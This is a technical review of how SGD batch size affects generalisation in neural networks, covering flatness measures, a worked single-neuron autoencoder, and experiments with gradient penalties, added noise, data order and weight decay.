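On CIFAR-10 the flattest network was not the most accurate. The comparison used the same number of passes over the data for each batch size, so batch 32 got 16 times as many updates as batch 512, and the learning rate was never tuned to the batch size. The new measure also adds little here, because it is between about 430 and 500 times plain sharpness in every row. The practical version uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is larger than most of the entries, the measure is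 plain sharpness multiplied by a fixed number. According to the paper, this version is only approximately unaffected by rescaling.

The learning-rate experiment by Ahmed and colleagues is a cleaner test of flatness, since every run used a batch size of 128 and had the same number of passes through the data and of updates. On CIFAR-10, the Fisher-based sharpness fell steadily as the learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.1, but test accuracy peaked at 80.7% at a rate of 0.01 and dropped to 60.9% at 0.1, where sharpness was lowest. They attribute this to unstable training at the highest rate. They also conclude from a bound on the generalisation gap that flatter minima generalise better, but the bound as printed has sharpness in its denominator, so it falls as sharpness rises, the opposite of what their conclusion requires.

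Another fix, relative flatness, multiplies a layer's curvature by the squared size of its weights. In the two-weight model, the curvature with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2^2$, so the product is $(w_1w_2)^2$, which rescaling doesn't change. Relative flatness is awkward to compute exactly, so researchers often replace it with a simpler upper bound for the last layer of a classifier. Opazo (2026) showed in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* that this bound has its own rescaling problem.

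The last layer gives each class a score, and the predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore changes neither the predictions nor the exact relative flatness. But it can make the substitute arbitrarily large, because the substitute contains the squared size of those weights. Even the common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the substitute on average, compared with weights centred on their mean.

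This matters when researchers use the measure as a training penalty to test whether flatness causes generalisation. In 45 tests, Opazo took pairs of networks with identical predictions and gave each network one update with the penalty, after which their predictions diverged. Subtracting the average class's weights before computing the measure fixed the problem. The tests did not examine batch size. The subtraction makes the measure consistent under this symmetry, but it doesn't establish that a flatter network will have a lower test error.

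### Flat minima that generalise badly

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured flatness by volume. They started from the trained weights and moved in 500 random directions, scaled to each layer's weights, until the training loss passed a threshold. They used the distances to estimate the volume of the low-loss region. For a network with $n$ weights, a minimum twice as wide in every direction has $2^n$ times the volume, so volumes can differ enormously between minima.

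In one experiment, researchers trained networks on small and large portions of the same dataset, then measured every network's loss on the small portion. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the minima reached with little data were much larger in volume, and so flatter, than those reached with more, but the networks trained on little data did far worse on new images. The weights that generalised best were sharp minima of the small portion's loss, which training on that portion alone never found. The result shows that flatter minima don't always generalise better, but it doesn't test the effect of noise, because the experiment varied the amount of data and not the batch size.

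The measure was more useful within a single training set. When the researchers added wrongly labelled examples to the training data, the resulting minima usually had much smaller volumes on the original data and generalised badly. Fan and colleagues also found, as Keskar and colleagues had, that volume rose with test accuracy when only the batch size varied. If those runs made equal passes over the data, as is usual, the smaller batches also got more updates, which could have produced both the larger volume and the better accuracy. Measuring sharpness in runs with equal updates and separately tuned learning rates would remove that difference. An autoencoder with a single hidden neuron is simple enough to work through by hand.

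## A one-neuron autoencoder worked through

The smallest autoencoder has a single neuron. It compresses the input to one number and is trained to rebuild the input from that number. In *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning*, Ghosh, Frei and colleagues (2025) worked out which solution training reaches at every batch size. All batch sizes reach the same training loss, but the full batch ends with different weights from any smaller batch.

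### Many equally good fits

The neuron has one weight vector $w$, which it uses both to compress the input and to rebuild it. For an input $x$ it computes the overlap $w\cdot x$ and outputs $w$ multiplied by that number. A ReLU version outputs zero when the overlap is negative. The loss is half the squared distance between input and output.

The training set has $N$ vectors $a_1,\dots,a_N$, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. With $c_i=w\cdot a_i$ for the overlap with example $i$, the loss on that example is

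$$\ell_i=\tfrac12-c_i^2+\tfrac12c_i^2\|w\|^2$$

The average loss over the training set is lowest, at $(N-1)/(2N)$, when $w$ is any linear combination of the data points with length 1. For a ReLU neuron, $w$ must also have no negative overlaps with the data points.

The two data points are $P=(1,0)$ and $Q=(0,1)$, and the weights are $(p,q)$. At weights $(0.8,0.6)$, the loss is 0.18 on $P$ and 0.32 on $Q$. At $(1,0)$, it is 0 on $P$ and 0.5 on $Q$, because the neuron reproduces $P$ perfectly and outputs zero for $Q$. The average loss is 0.25 at both settings, which is the lowest possible.

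### Two data points with the full batch

With both points in every batch, one update is

$$p\leftarrow p\,[1+\epsilon(1-p^2-q^2)],\qquad q\leftarrow q\,[1+\epsilon(1-p^2-q^2)]$$

The two weights grow by the same factor at each update, so their ratio keeps its random starting value. From $(0.08,0.06)$ with a learning rate of 0.2, the first update multiplies both by 1.198. After 20 updates the weight vector has grown from length 0.1 to 0.99, and it converges to $(0.8,0.6)$.

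### Two data points, one at a time

With batch size 1, an update on $P$ is

$$p\leftarrow p\,[1+\epsilon(2-2p^2-q^2)],\qquad q\leftarrow q\,(1-\epsilon p^2)$$

and an update on $Q$ is the same with $p$ and $q$ swapped. Suppose we switch to these updates at $(0.8,0.6)$, where full-batch training stopped. The gradient for $P$ there is $(-0.288,0.384)$ and the gradient for $Q$ is exactly the opposite. The full batch adds them and gets zero, but a single example still moves the weights. Two random draws give four equally likely results.

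| Examples drawn | Weights after two updates | Angle from $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| $P$, $P$ | (0.901, 0.446) | 26.3° |
| $P$, $Q$ | (0.811, 0.598) | 36.4° |
| $Q$, $P$ | (0.808, 0.602) | 36.7° |
| $Q$, $Q$ | (0.674, 0.749) | 48.0° |
| Both, twice (full batch) | (0.800, 0.600) | 36.9° |

The four angles average 36.9°, the angle at the start, so random draws don't favour either data point on average. But the swings depend on where the weights are. On the circle of best fits, each example's gradient has length $pq$, which is 0.48 at $(0.8,0.6)$ and zero at $P$ and at $Q$. The weights therefore wander around the circle until they come so close to a data point that the swings die out. An unbiased walk from 36.9° that can stop only at 0° or 90° stops at 90° with probability 36.9/90, so about 41% of runs should end at $Q$ and 59% at $P$. (This calculation assumes a small learning rate.)

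Near $P$, $p$ is about 1 and $q$ is small. Drawing $P$ multiplies $q$ by 0.8, and drawing $Q$ multiplies it by 1.2. One draw of each multiplies it by $0.8\times1.2=0.96$, so $q$ loses 4% per pair and shrinks tenfold in about 56 pairs. Random draws give uneven numbers of $P$ and $Q$, but over many draws the steady loss outweighs this variation, and $q$ goes to zero. Over 1,000 draws the natural logarithm of $q$ falls by about 20, give or take 6, which typically makes $q$ about a billion times smaller.

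The average of $q$ over many runs hardly changes near $P$, since 0.8 and 1.2 average to 1. A few runs in which $q$ grew large keep the average from falling. In least squares, too, the average over small-batch runs matched the full-batch path, but here individual runs end far from that path and fit the training set equally well.

### A fixed order does it too

The angle moves towards $P$ even without randomness. In the table, drawing each point once, in either order, moves it by 0.3° on average. This is the effect of the hidden penalty that Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived for shuffled passes. On the circle, the mean squared length of the single-example gradients is $p^2q^2$, which decreases towards the nearer data point. Their formula predicts a movement of 0.31° per pass.

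The 2023 preprint of *The Effect of SGD Batch Size on Autoencoder Learning* proves that training also ends at a single data point when updates strictly alternate between two data points, $P$ and $Q$. The proof assumes that training starts at least as close to $P$ as to $Q$ and that the first update uses $P$. Under these conditions, training always ends at $P$. The preprint suggests that using only part of the data in each update matters more than choosing that part at random.

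An earlier workshop paper, *Gradient dynamics of single-neuron autoencoders on orthogonal data* (2022), reports one run each with the full batch, alternating order and random order, all starting from $(0.1,0.08)$ with a learning rate of 0.25. The full-batch run ended at $(0.781,0.625)$ and the alternating run at $P$. The random run ended at $Q$ because, by chance, it drew $Q$ more often early on.

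### Any number of data points

The same thing happens with $N$ data points, provided that the starting weights have length below 1 and $\epsilon/B$ is at most 1/5. (The researchers add up the gradients in a batch where this report averages them, so their step size is our $\epsilon/B$.)

- **Full batch.** The weights end at the part of the starting vector that lies among the data points, rescaled to length 1. With as many data points as input dimensions, a linear neuron ends in exactly its starting direction. A ReLU neuron loses the data points whose overlap was negative at the start, usually about half, and ends roughly 45° away.
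- **Any smaller batch.** With probability 1, the weights end at a single data point, or at minus one for a linear neuron. Almost every other overlap a random start had is gone, so in many dimensions the final vector is nearly at right angles to the starting one.

In their proof, Ghosh and colleagues track the logarithm of the ratio of the largest overlap to the sum of the others. At batch size 1, once that ratio is large, its logarithm rises by at least about $\epsilon^2/(2N)$ per update on average. Because a single update can change the logarithm only by a limited amount, this average rise makes it tend to infinity.

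Simulations in the workshop paper are consistent with this. With 100 input dimensions, the full-batch solution's overlap with its closest data point, averaged over 100 trials, was 0.39 for 80 data points and 0.61 for 20. Batch size 1 gave an overlap of 1.0 in both cases, whether the order was random or fixed.

The theorem concerns runs of unlimited length, and a fixed number of updates changes the picture a good deal. Suppose the weights are already close to one data point $a_1$, and look at the small overlap left with another, $a_2$. A batch that contains $a_1$ but not $a_2$ multiplies it by $1-\epsilon/B$, and a batch that contains $a_2$ but not $a_1$ multiplies it by $1+\epsilon/B$. A batch with both or neither leaves it alone. Only batches that separate the two points can remove the overlap, and the full batch never separates them. Averaging the logarithms gives a shrinkage per update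 of about

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{N}\cdot\frac{N-B}{B\,(N-1)}$$

The second factor is the $1/B$ law for gradient noise with the correction for drawing without replacement. With 100 data points and a learning rate of 0.2, the overlap takes this long to shrink tenfold:

| Batch size | Updates (approx.) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5,600 |
| 10 | 63,000 |
| 50 | 570,000 |
| 99 | 56 million |
| 100 | never |

The theorem puts batches of 1 and 99 on the same side, but in any run of normal length a batch of 99 would be indistinguishable from the full batch. Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size reverses much of this. With that scaling, batch 50 would shrink the overlap about 25 times faster per update than batch 1, and only batches close to the whole training set would be slow.

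### Which solution is sharper

Ghosh and colleagues compare the curvature of the loss at the two kinds of solution for the ReLU neuron. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is $4/N$ at both, so the usual measure of sharpness can't tell them apart. They then use the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, which measures average curvature over random directions. With $d$ input dimensions and $k$ data points that overlap positively with the starting weights, the traces are

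$$\text{full batch: }\frac{2d+8-N-k}{2N},\qquad\text{smaller batches: }\frac{2d+7-N}{2N}$$

| Data points | Input dimensions | Positive overlaps at start | Largest eigenvalue, both | Trace, full batch | Trace, smaller batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.54 |

Whenever $k$ is more than 1, the small-batch solution is sharper, the opposite of what Keskar and colleagues reported for large networks. The formulas give a difference of $(k-1)/(2N)$, or about 1/4 for a large training set. The preprint's text gives 1/2, which matches an older trace formula in the workshop paper and is probably left over from it, but the small-batch solution is sharper by either figure.

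The difference comes entirely from the kink in the ReLU. At $(0.8,0.6)$ the weights can slide both ways along the quarter circle of best fits without changing the loss. At $(1,0)$ they are at the end of the quarter circle. Moving towards $Q$ leaves the loss unchanged, but moving away from $Q$ raises it, because a ReLU neuron with a negative overlap outputs zero for $Q$. This one-sided rise enters the trace at half its strength, which adds the extra 0.25 in the first row. A linear neuron's best fits have no such end point, and its loss has the same shape around each of them, so its dense and sparse solutions have identical eigenvalues.

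This is a counterexample to the general claim that smaller batches find flatter minima, at least when the trace is the measure. It is much weaker evidence against the version based on the stability limit. The theorem allows a full-batch learning rate of at most $N/5$, while the stability limit at these solutions is $N/2$, so instability never forces the weights away from them. Small batches select a solution where every single-example gradient is zero, which in this network happens to be slightly sharper.

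### What the model leaves out

Test error in this model doesn't depend on batch size in an interesting way. If new inputs are copies of the training points in equal proportions, the test loss equals the training loss for every best fit. The best fits also have the same test loss as each other if new inputs point in random directions among the data points. They differ only when new inputs favour some data points over others. If every new input were $Q$, the dense solution $(0.8,0.6)$ would have a loss of 0.32, and a small-batch run would have a loss of 0 or 0.5, depending on where it ended.

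The researchers see the sparse solution as a stronger form of feature learning because it depends on the data and hardly at all on the random initialisation. That is fair if the data points are the basic patterns from which all inputs are built. If they are noisy samples of something else, the neuron has memorised one training example and discarded the rest, which is not what one would want from regularisation.

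The choice among equal fits also depends on the data varying equally in every direction. *some notes on the mathematics of toy autoencoding problems*, a LessWrong post, analyzes the linear autoencoder when the data vary more in some directions than in others. A network with one hidden neuron then has a single best fit, along the direction of greatest variation, so batch size can't affect which of several equally good fits training reaches. A ReLU neuron or a larger network might still have several, but the theorems don't cover those cases.

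The model's data points are all at right angles to one another, which isn't possible for the MNIST training set in the equal-update runs. That set had 50,000 digits of 784 pixels each, and at most 784 non-zero vectors of that size can be at right angles to one another. Those runs also fitted their data closely, while one neuron barely fits anything. With 100 data points, its best possible training loss is 0.495, against 0.5 for a neuron that always outputs zero. Every batch size also ends at the same training loss, so the model doesn't reproduce the closer fit that larger batches gave the LSTM and the image classifiers.

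## Separating lost noise from extra fitting

When a larger batch does worse on new data after the same number of updates, there are two likely causes. Its gradient noise is weaker, and tuning has often given it a higher learning rate, which in effect lets it fit the training set for longer. The effective training time equals the temperature times the number of examples processed. At a fixed number of updates, doubling the batch size doubles the number of examples, so either the effective training time doubles, the temperature halves, or each changes by part of that factor. The tuned learning rate shows how a given run divided the change.

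### Learning rates in the 2020 tables

Smith and colleagues reported the best learning rate at each batch size for their equal-update runs. Where that rate doubled along with the batch size, the temperature stayed the same and the effective training time doubled. Where the rate stayed the same as the batch size doubled, only the noise fell. The effective training time did not change and, by the counting argument, neither did the total weight of each example in the updates. The tables therefore contain some unplanned controlled comparisons, though this reading is an inference from the published numbers.

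| Network | Batch size | Effective learning rate | Temperature | Effective training time | Change in test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 64 to 128 | 2.8 to 5.6 | same | doubles | +0.052 nats per word |
| LSTM | 128 to 256 | 5.6 | halves | same | +0.069 nats per word |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100, no batch normalisation | 128 to 256 | 0.1 to 0.2 | same | doubles | +0.5 points of error |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100, no batch normalisation | 256 to 2,048 | 0.2 | falls 8-fold | same | +4.7 points of error |
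| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10, no batch normalisation | 64 to 128 | 0.25 to 0.5 | same | doubles | −0.2 points of error |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10, no batch normalisation | 128 to 2,048 | 0.5 | falls 16-fold | same | +1.6 points of error |
| Autoencoder | 64 to 4,096 | 0.08 | falls 64-fold | same | +0.07 squared error (2.4%) |

The CIFAR-100 results separate the two effects most clearly. The best learning rate doubled with each doubling of the batch from 32 to 256, so the temperature stayed constant, and test error was 22.1%, 21.0%, 20.6% and 21.1%. Beyond 256 the best rate stopped rising, so the temperature fell, and test error climbed to 25.8%. About nine tenths of the rise from the lowest error therefore came after the temperature began to fall. The training loss was already close to zero at nearly every batch size, so closer fitting doesn't explain much of the rise. On CIFAR-10, too, the best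 batch size, 128, was the largest that kept the full temperature.

In the LSTM, longer effective training and lower noise account for similar shares of the rise. But the training loss fell by just 0.09 nats when the effective training time doubled, compared with 0.30 when only the noise fell. Less noisy gradients let the model fit its training text much more closely at the same learning rate and number of updates. Since lower noise is one cause of the extra fitting in this network, it makes little sense to treat the two as competing explanations.

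The autoencoder's test error rose by 0.04 when the batch grew from 64 to 256, by 0.05 in total at 1,024 and by 0.07 at 4,096. Going from 64 to 256 removes three quarters of the noise variance. If the harm were proportional to the variance removed, the first increase would imply a total of 0.05 at 1,024, which is about right, and 0.053 at 4,096, which is a little low. Training error barely changed, so this looks like a small effect of lost noise alone.

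There are several reasons not to lean too hard on the numbers:

- **The grids were coarse.** The image networks' rates are a factor of two apart. The comparisons are still between runs that used exactly these rates, but a finer search might have improved some batch sizes more than others, enough to shift a difference of half a point.
- **The LSTM used dropout.** Each sequence in a batch gets its own random pattern of disabled connections, so a larger batch averages out dropout noise along with the noise from choosing examples. Some of the noise lost between 128 and 256 is of this kind.
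- **The LSTM's successive batches were correlated.** A pass takes about 207 updates at batch 128 but 104 at batch 256. The two runs therefore differed in how the text was cut up as well as in noise.
- **Temperature may be the wrong measure for the LSTM.** If $\epsilon/\sqrt B$ measures the noise better, as the square-root scaling of its learning rate suggests, the value is 0.35 at batch 64, 0.50 at 128 and 0.35 again at 256. The runs at 64 and 256 would then have had equal noise, and the doubled training time could explain the entire difference between them.

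The last point completely changes the result for the LSTM, so the split is much more reliable for the image networks, which did follow the linear rule while their batches were small.

### Stopping the larger batch earlier

If a larger batch does worse only because it trains for too long, stopping it sooner should remove the harm. This seems to be true of the LSTM, at least up to batch 128. In Smith and colleagues' equal-pass runs, a batch of 128 trained for 8,280 updates and did about as well as a batch of 64. When it continued to 16,560 updates, it ended more than four points worse, consistent with the rise beyond 56 passes at batch 64.

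The evidence for batch size 256 is incomplete because one experiment used too few updates to fit the training text well and the other used enough to overfit. With an intermediate number of updates, it might perform as well as the smaller batches.

In the autoencoder, the best learning rate for test error fell as the runs got longer. A lower rate weakens the noise and also slows the fitting, so for this network avoiding the extra fitting reduced test error more than keeping the noise would have.

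Stopping early didn't fix the Wide-ResNet's higher test error at batch 16,384, so training for too long can't explain it. The same holds for the transformers that Min trained on repeated text, where batches of 512 did clearly worse than batches of 64 even when each run was stopped at its best point.

### A gradient penalty at equal updates

A more direct test is to keep the large batch and add back only the regularisation that small batches are thought to provide. Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022) did this with a ResNet-18 image classifier in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*. Every run made 50,000 updates, with a batch size of 128 or 5,120, and continued well after the network had classified every training image correctly. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, so the small-batch runs made 128 passes through the data and the large-batch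 runs made 5,120. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and used no momentum or weight decay.

They divided each large batch into 40 blocks of 128 images and added to the loss a multiple of the blocks' mean squared gradient length:

$$L_B(w)+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{40}\sum_{k=1}^{40}\|g_k(w)\|^2$$

This has the same form as the hidden penalty that Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived for small batches. A second version, the Fisher penalty, computes the gradients with labels drawn at random from the network's own predictions instead of the true labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. (SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and Tiny-ImageNet is a cut-down ImageNet.)

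| Images | Batch 128 | Batch 5,120 | Batch 5,120, gradient penalty | Batch 5,120, Fisher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.33 | 90.00 | 91.98 | 91.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.01 | 66.45 | 70.22 | 71.19 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 39.64 | 27.71 | 37.78 | 40.25 |
| SVHN | 93.69 | 90.37 | 92.77 | 93.72 |

The gradient penalty recovered between 72% and 85% of the lost accuracy, and the Fisher penalty recovered all of it except on CIFAR-10. The penalised networks still passed over the images 40 times as often as the small-batch networks, so the repetition did no lasting harm once the penalty was added.

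All of these CIFAR-10 runs used a learning rate of 0.1, so the comparison holds effective training time fixed. The large batch lost 2.3 points when its noise variance fell 40-fold. At this learning rate, the theory gives the hidden penalty a coefficient of $0.1/4=0.025$. The best explicit coefficient was 0.01 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, within a factor of 2.5 of the theoretical value.

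A regulariser can close a gap without replacing whatever caused it, but two further results link the gradient penalty more specifically to the lost noise. When Novack and colleagues computed the penalty on blocks of 2,560 images, half the batch, CIFAR-100 accuracy was 64.2%, worse than with no penalty. This is expected if the useful part of the penalty is the spread between small blocks. Penalising how fast the network's outputs change with its weights, regardless of how wrong those outputs were, left CIFAR-100 accuracy unchanged at about 66%.

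The same group closed most of the gap on only one dataset with a method unrelated to the penalty. They fixed the length of every large-batch step and kept only the gradient's direction. This gave 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, nearly as good as small batches, but 66.8% on CIFAR-100, against 71.2% for small batches. They argue that researchers in this area rely too much on CIFAR-10, citing the full-batch experiments of Geiping and colleagues as one example.

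### Full-batch training with clipping and a penalty

Geiping and colleagues had to change the usual method in several ways before full-batch training matched small-batch training on CIFAR-10. Their ResNet-18 reached 95.70% accuracy with batches of 128 after 117,000 updates. They then switched to the full batch and introduced the changes in stages.

| Training method | Updates | Passes | Final training loss | Test accuracy (%) |
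|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 117,000 | 300 | 0.0017 | 95.70 |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 300 | 0.521 | 75.42 |
| Longer run, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.035 | 87.36 |
| Also gradient clipping | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.0017 | 93.85 |
| Also a gradient penalty on blocks of 128, higher learning rate | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.54 |
| The same with blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.0016 | 95.68 |

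Full-batch training starts 20 points behind small-batch training in test accuracy, and better optimisation recovers 18 of them. The longer run gives it time to fit, and clipping limits the sudden loss spikes that occur when training near the stability limit. The training loss then equals that of the small-batch run, but test accuracy is still 1.85 points lower. Poor fitting can't explain this remaining gap, and the penalty recovers almost exactly that much.

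Adding the penalty to small-batch training changed its accuracy from 95.70% to 95.81%, which is within the variation between runs. Small-batch training apparently has enough of this regularisation already. The penalty isn't enough by itself, since full-batch training with the penalty but no clipping reached only 91.1%.

The images in these runs were randomly flipped and cropped, which is also a source of randomness, so Geiping and colleagues repeated the experiment without that randomness. Accuracy was 89.2% for the full batch and 90.1% for small batches after retuning. On a dataset enlarged tenfold, with the flips and crops chosen once and then kept fixed, accuracy was 95.1% and 95.2%, respectively.

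These results don't answer the equal-update question, because the small-batch run made 39 times as many updates. The method also computes a separate gradient for every block of 32 images, so it falls outside the theorem of Amir, Carmon and colleagues, which covers methods that use only the full-batch gradient and loss. The experiment does establish that the benefit of small batches on this dataset doesn't require randomness, since a deterministic penalty can provide it, though with much more computation.

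### Adding noise to large-batch gradients

It is also possible to put the noise itself back. To give a batch of size $B_L$ the noise of a smaller batch $B_S$, one has to add random noise whose covariance is that of the single-example gradients multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{B_S}-\frac{1}{B_L}$$

Wen, Luk and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Large-Batch Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise*, tried this with batches of 4,096 and 128, for which the factor is about 1/132. With noise that copied the full covariance, including the correlations between weights, a ResNet-44 fitted its CIFAR-10 training images about as slowly as it did with batches of 128. With noise that copied only the variance of each weight, it fitted them nearly as fast as with ordinary large batches, and after equal numbers of passes through the data it reached roughly the accuracy of small-batch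 training.

This experiment helps tell the two causes apart, because the added noise improved test accuracy without slowing the fit much. However, the large batches had 32 times fewer updates, and the experiment does not cover the long runs in which large batches overfit. The result is also in some tension with Andreyev and Beneventano's finding that noise of this second kind doesn't keep the sharpness low. If both results are right, the noise can help accuracy through something other than flatness.

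Other attempts have worked less well. Geiping and colleagues added simple random noise to their untuned full-batch run, which got 61.4% with one kind of noise, 79.3% with another and 75.4% with none. That isn't a fair test of the idea, since the run was already failing to fit its training images. Novack and colleagues tested a method in which each update's noise partly cancels the noise from the update before. It had beaten small batches on CIFAR-10 in earlier work, but on CIFAR-100 the best of six settings got 67.5%, compared with 66.2% for a plain large batch and 71.2% for a small one.

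The record may be mixed because the pattern of the noise across weights matters more than its exact distribution. *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD* (2019) reports that the type of random noise isn't crucial as long as its size and covariance are suitable. But when Min added structured noise to a transformer's large-batch updates, the gradients spiked repeatedly and no run trained stably. AdamW could be part of the reason, because it includes any added noise in its running averages and then uses them to rescale each weight's step.

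### Data order in the 2026 transformers

Min had more success with the other half of the problem, the repeated text. The sweep that gave the U-shaped curve cut the documents into sequences once and reshuffled the sequences on every pass. For the largest model, Min then compared this with two alternatives. One repeated the same batches in the same order, and the other repacked the documents on each pass, so the model saw each passage in different surroundings. Each entry below is the lowest validation loss after separate tuning.

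| Data order | Batch 64: loss | Passes | Updates (approx.) | Batch 512: loss | Passes | Updates (approx.) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same batches every pass | 3.011 | 16 | 61,000 | 3.205 | 8 | 3,800 | 0.194 |
| Sequences reshuffled | 2.977 | 20 | 76,000 | 3.124 | 8 | 3,800 | 0.147 |
| Documents repacked | 2.971 | 24 | 92,000 | 3.064 | 24 | 11,400 | 0.093 |

Varying the text more from pass to pass more than halved the gap between the two batch sizes. Loss fell by 0.141 for the large batch and by 0.040 for the small batch. We would expect this if the large batch does worse because it leads the model to memorise particular sequences.

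The gaps come from runs with different numbers of updates, since the batch of 64 made between 8 and 20 times as many. But three results at batch 512 do match in both updates and passes. After 12 passes, or about 5,700 updates, the loss was 3.248 with identical batches, 3.198 with reshuffled sequences and 3.091 with repacked documents. After 8 passes, repacking had not yet helped (3.137, against 3.124 for reshuffling). So repacking helps only once the model has started to overfit, and the way the text repeats can change the loss by more than 0.1 nats at the same batch size and number of updates.

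Image classifiers seem much less sensitive to order. When Geiping and colleagues kept the same batches of 128 on every pass, accuracy fell from 95.70% to 95.25%. They attributed the drop to batch normalisation because a network with a different normalisation layer showed no clear difference.

### Weight decay

Weight decay is another regulariser that the batch size changes by accident, because it acts once per update. The total amount of shrinking is roughly learning rate × decay × updates. In the reshuffled runs above, this comes to about 23 for batch 64 and 2.3 for batch 512. The large batch thus had a tenth of the total decay even after tuning. With repacked documents, tuning picked a stronger decay and a longer run for batch 512, and the total rose to about 11, against 27 for batch 64. (These sums ignore the warm-up and the final fall in the learning rate.)

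This makes it hard to attribute the rest of the gap to gradient noise. Min found that tuning weight decay mattered a lot at batch size 512 but much less near the best batch size, where the best setting after one pass was still the best at the end of training. Kim and colleagues used a fixed batch size of 64 and still found that the best weight decay for repeated text was 30 times the usual value.

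Many training programs don't apply weight decay to the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Min tried decaying it, and also tying it, so that the model uses one table for both reading and predicting tokens.

| Recipe, with repacked documents | Batch 64 | Batch 512 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tables, no embedding decay | 2.971 | 3.064 | 0.093 |
| One shared table, no embedding decay | 2.971 | 3.061 | 0.090 |
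| Separate tables, embedding decay | 2.951 | 3.050 | 0.099 |
| One shared table, embedding decay | 2.946 | 3.030 | 0.084 |

Embedding decay improved both batch sizes by similar amounts, so the gap between them hardly changed. It acts more like a general regulariser than a replacement for small-batch noise. With the full recipe, though, the best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128. Min suggests that the added regularisation reduces the need for gradient noise, which seems plausible given how flat those models' curves are near the bottom.

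### Small batches in parallel

In the remaining experiments, Min tried to keep small-batch noise while spreading the work over many processors. Gradually shrinking the batch during training did not help, nor did training several copies of the model separately and merging their weights at the end. The most promising method was DiLoCo, in which several workers each make a series of small-batch updates to their own copy of the model, and an outer optimiser then combines their changes into one update.

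In theory this could work. Gu (2023), in *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?*, analysed a simpler relative, Local SGD, which periodically averages the workers' weights. According to the analysis, Local SGD drifts towards flatter regions faster than ordinary SGD. In experiments it also had better test accuracy, but only when the learning rate was small and training was long enough.

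Min ran DiLoCo with 32 updates per worker between synchronisations and 64 or 256 sequences per worker, starting from models that had already made two or four passes with batches of 1,024. After about 1,900 updates, its validation loss was 3.217, slightly better than ordinary training with batches of 512 (3.221) or 1,024 (3.226). After 5,700 updates, its loss was 3.128, worse than both ordinary runs (3.091 and 3.122). But DiLoCo scored higher on the HellaSwag benchmark at every training length, finishing at 45.8% against 43.2% for the better ordinary run.

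The two measures disagree, and the comparison favored DiLoCo because Min reported the best of four configurations separately for each measure. DiLoCo's lowest loss and highest accuracy may therefore come from different runs. The runs were also short, at fewer than 6,000 updates. If Gu's condition on training length carries over from Local SGD to DiLoCo, they may have ended before any benefit to the loss could appear.
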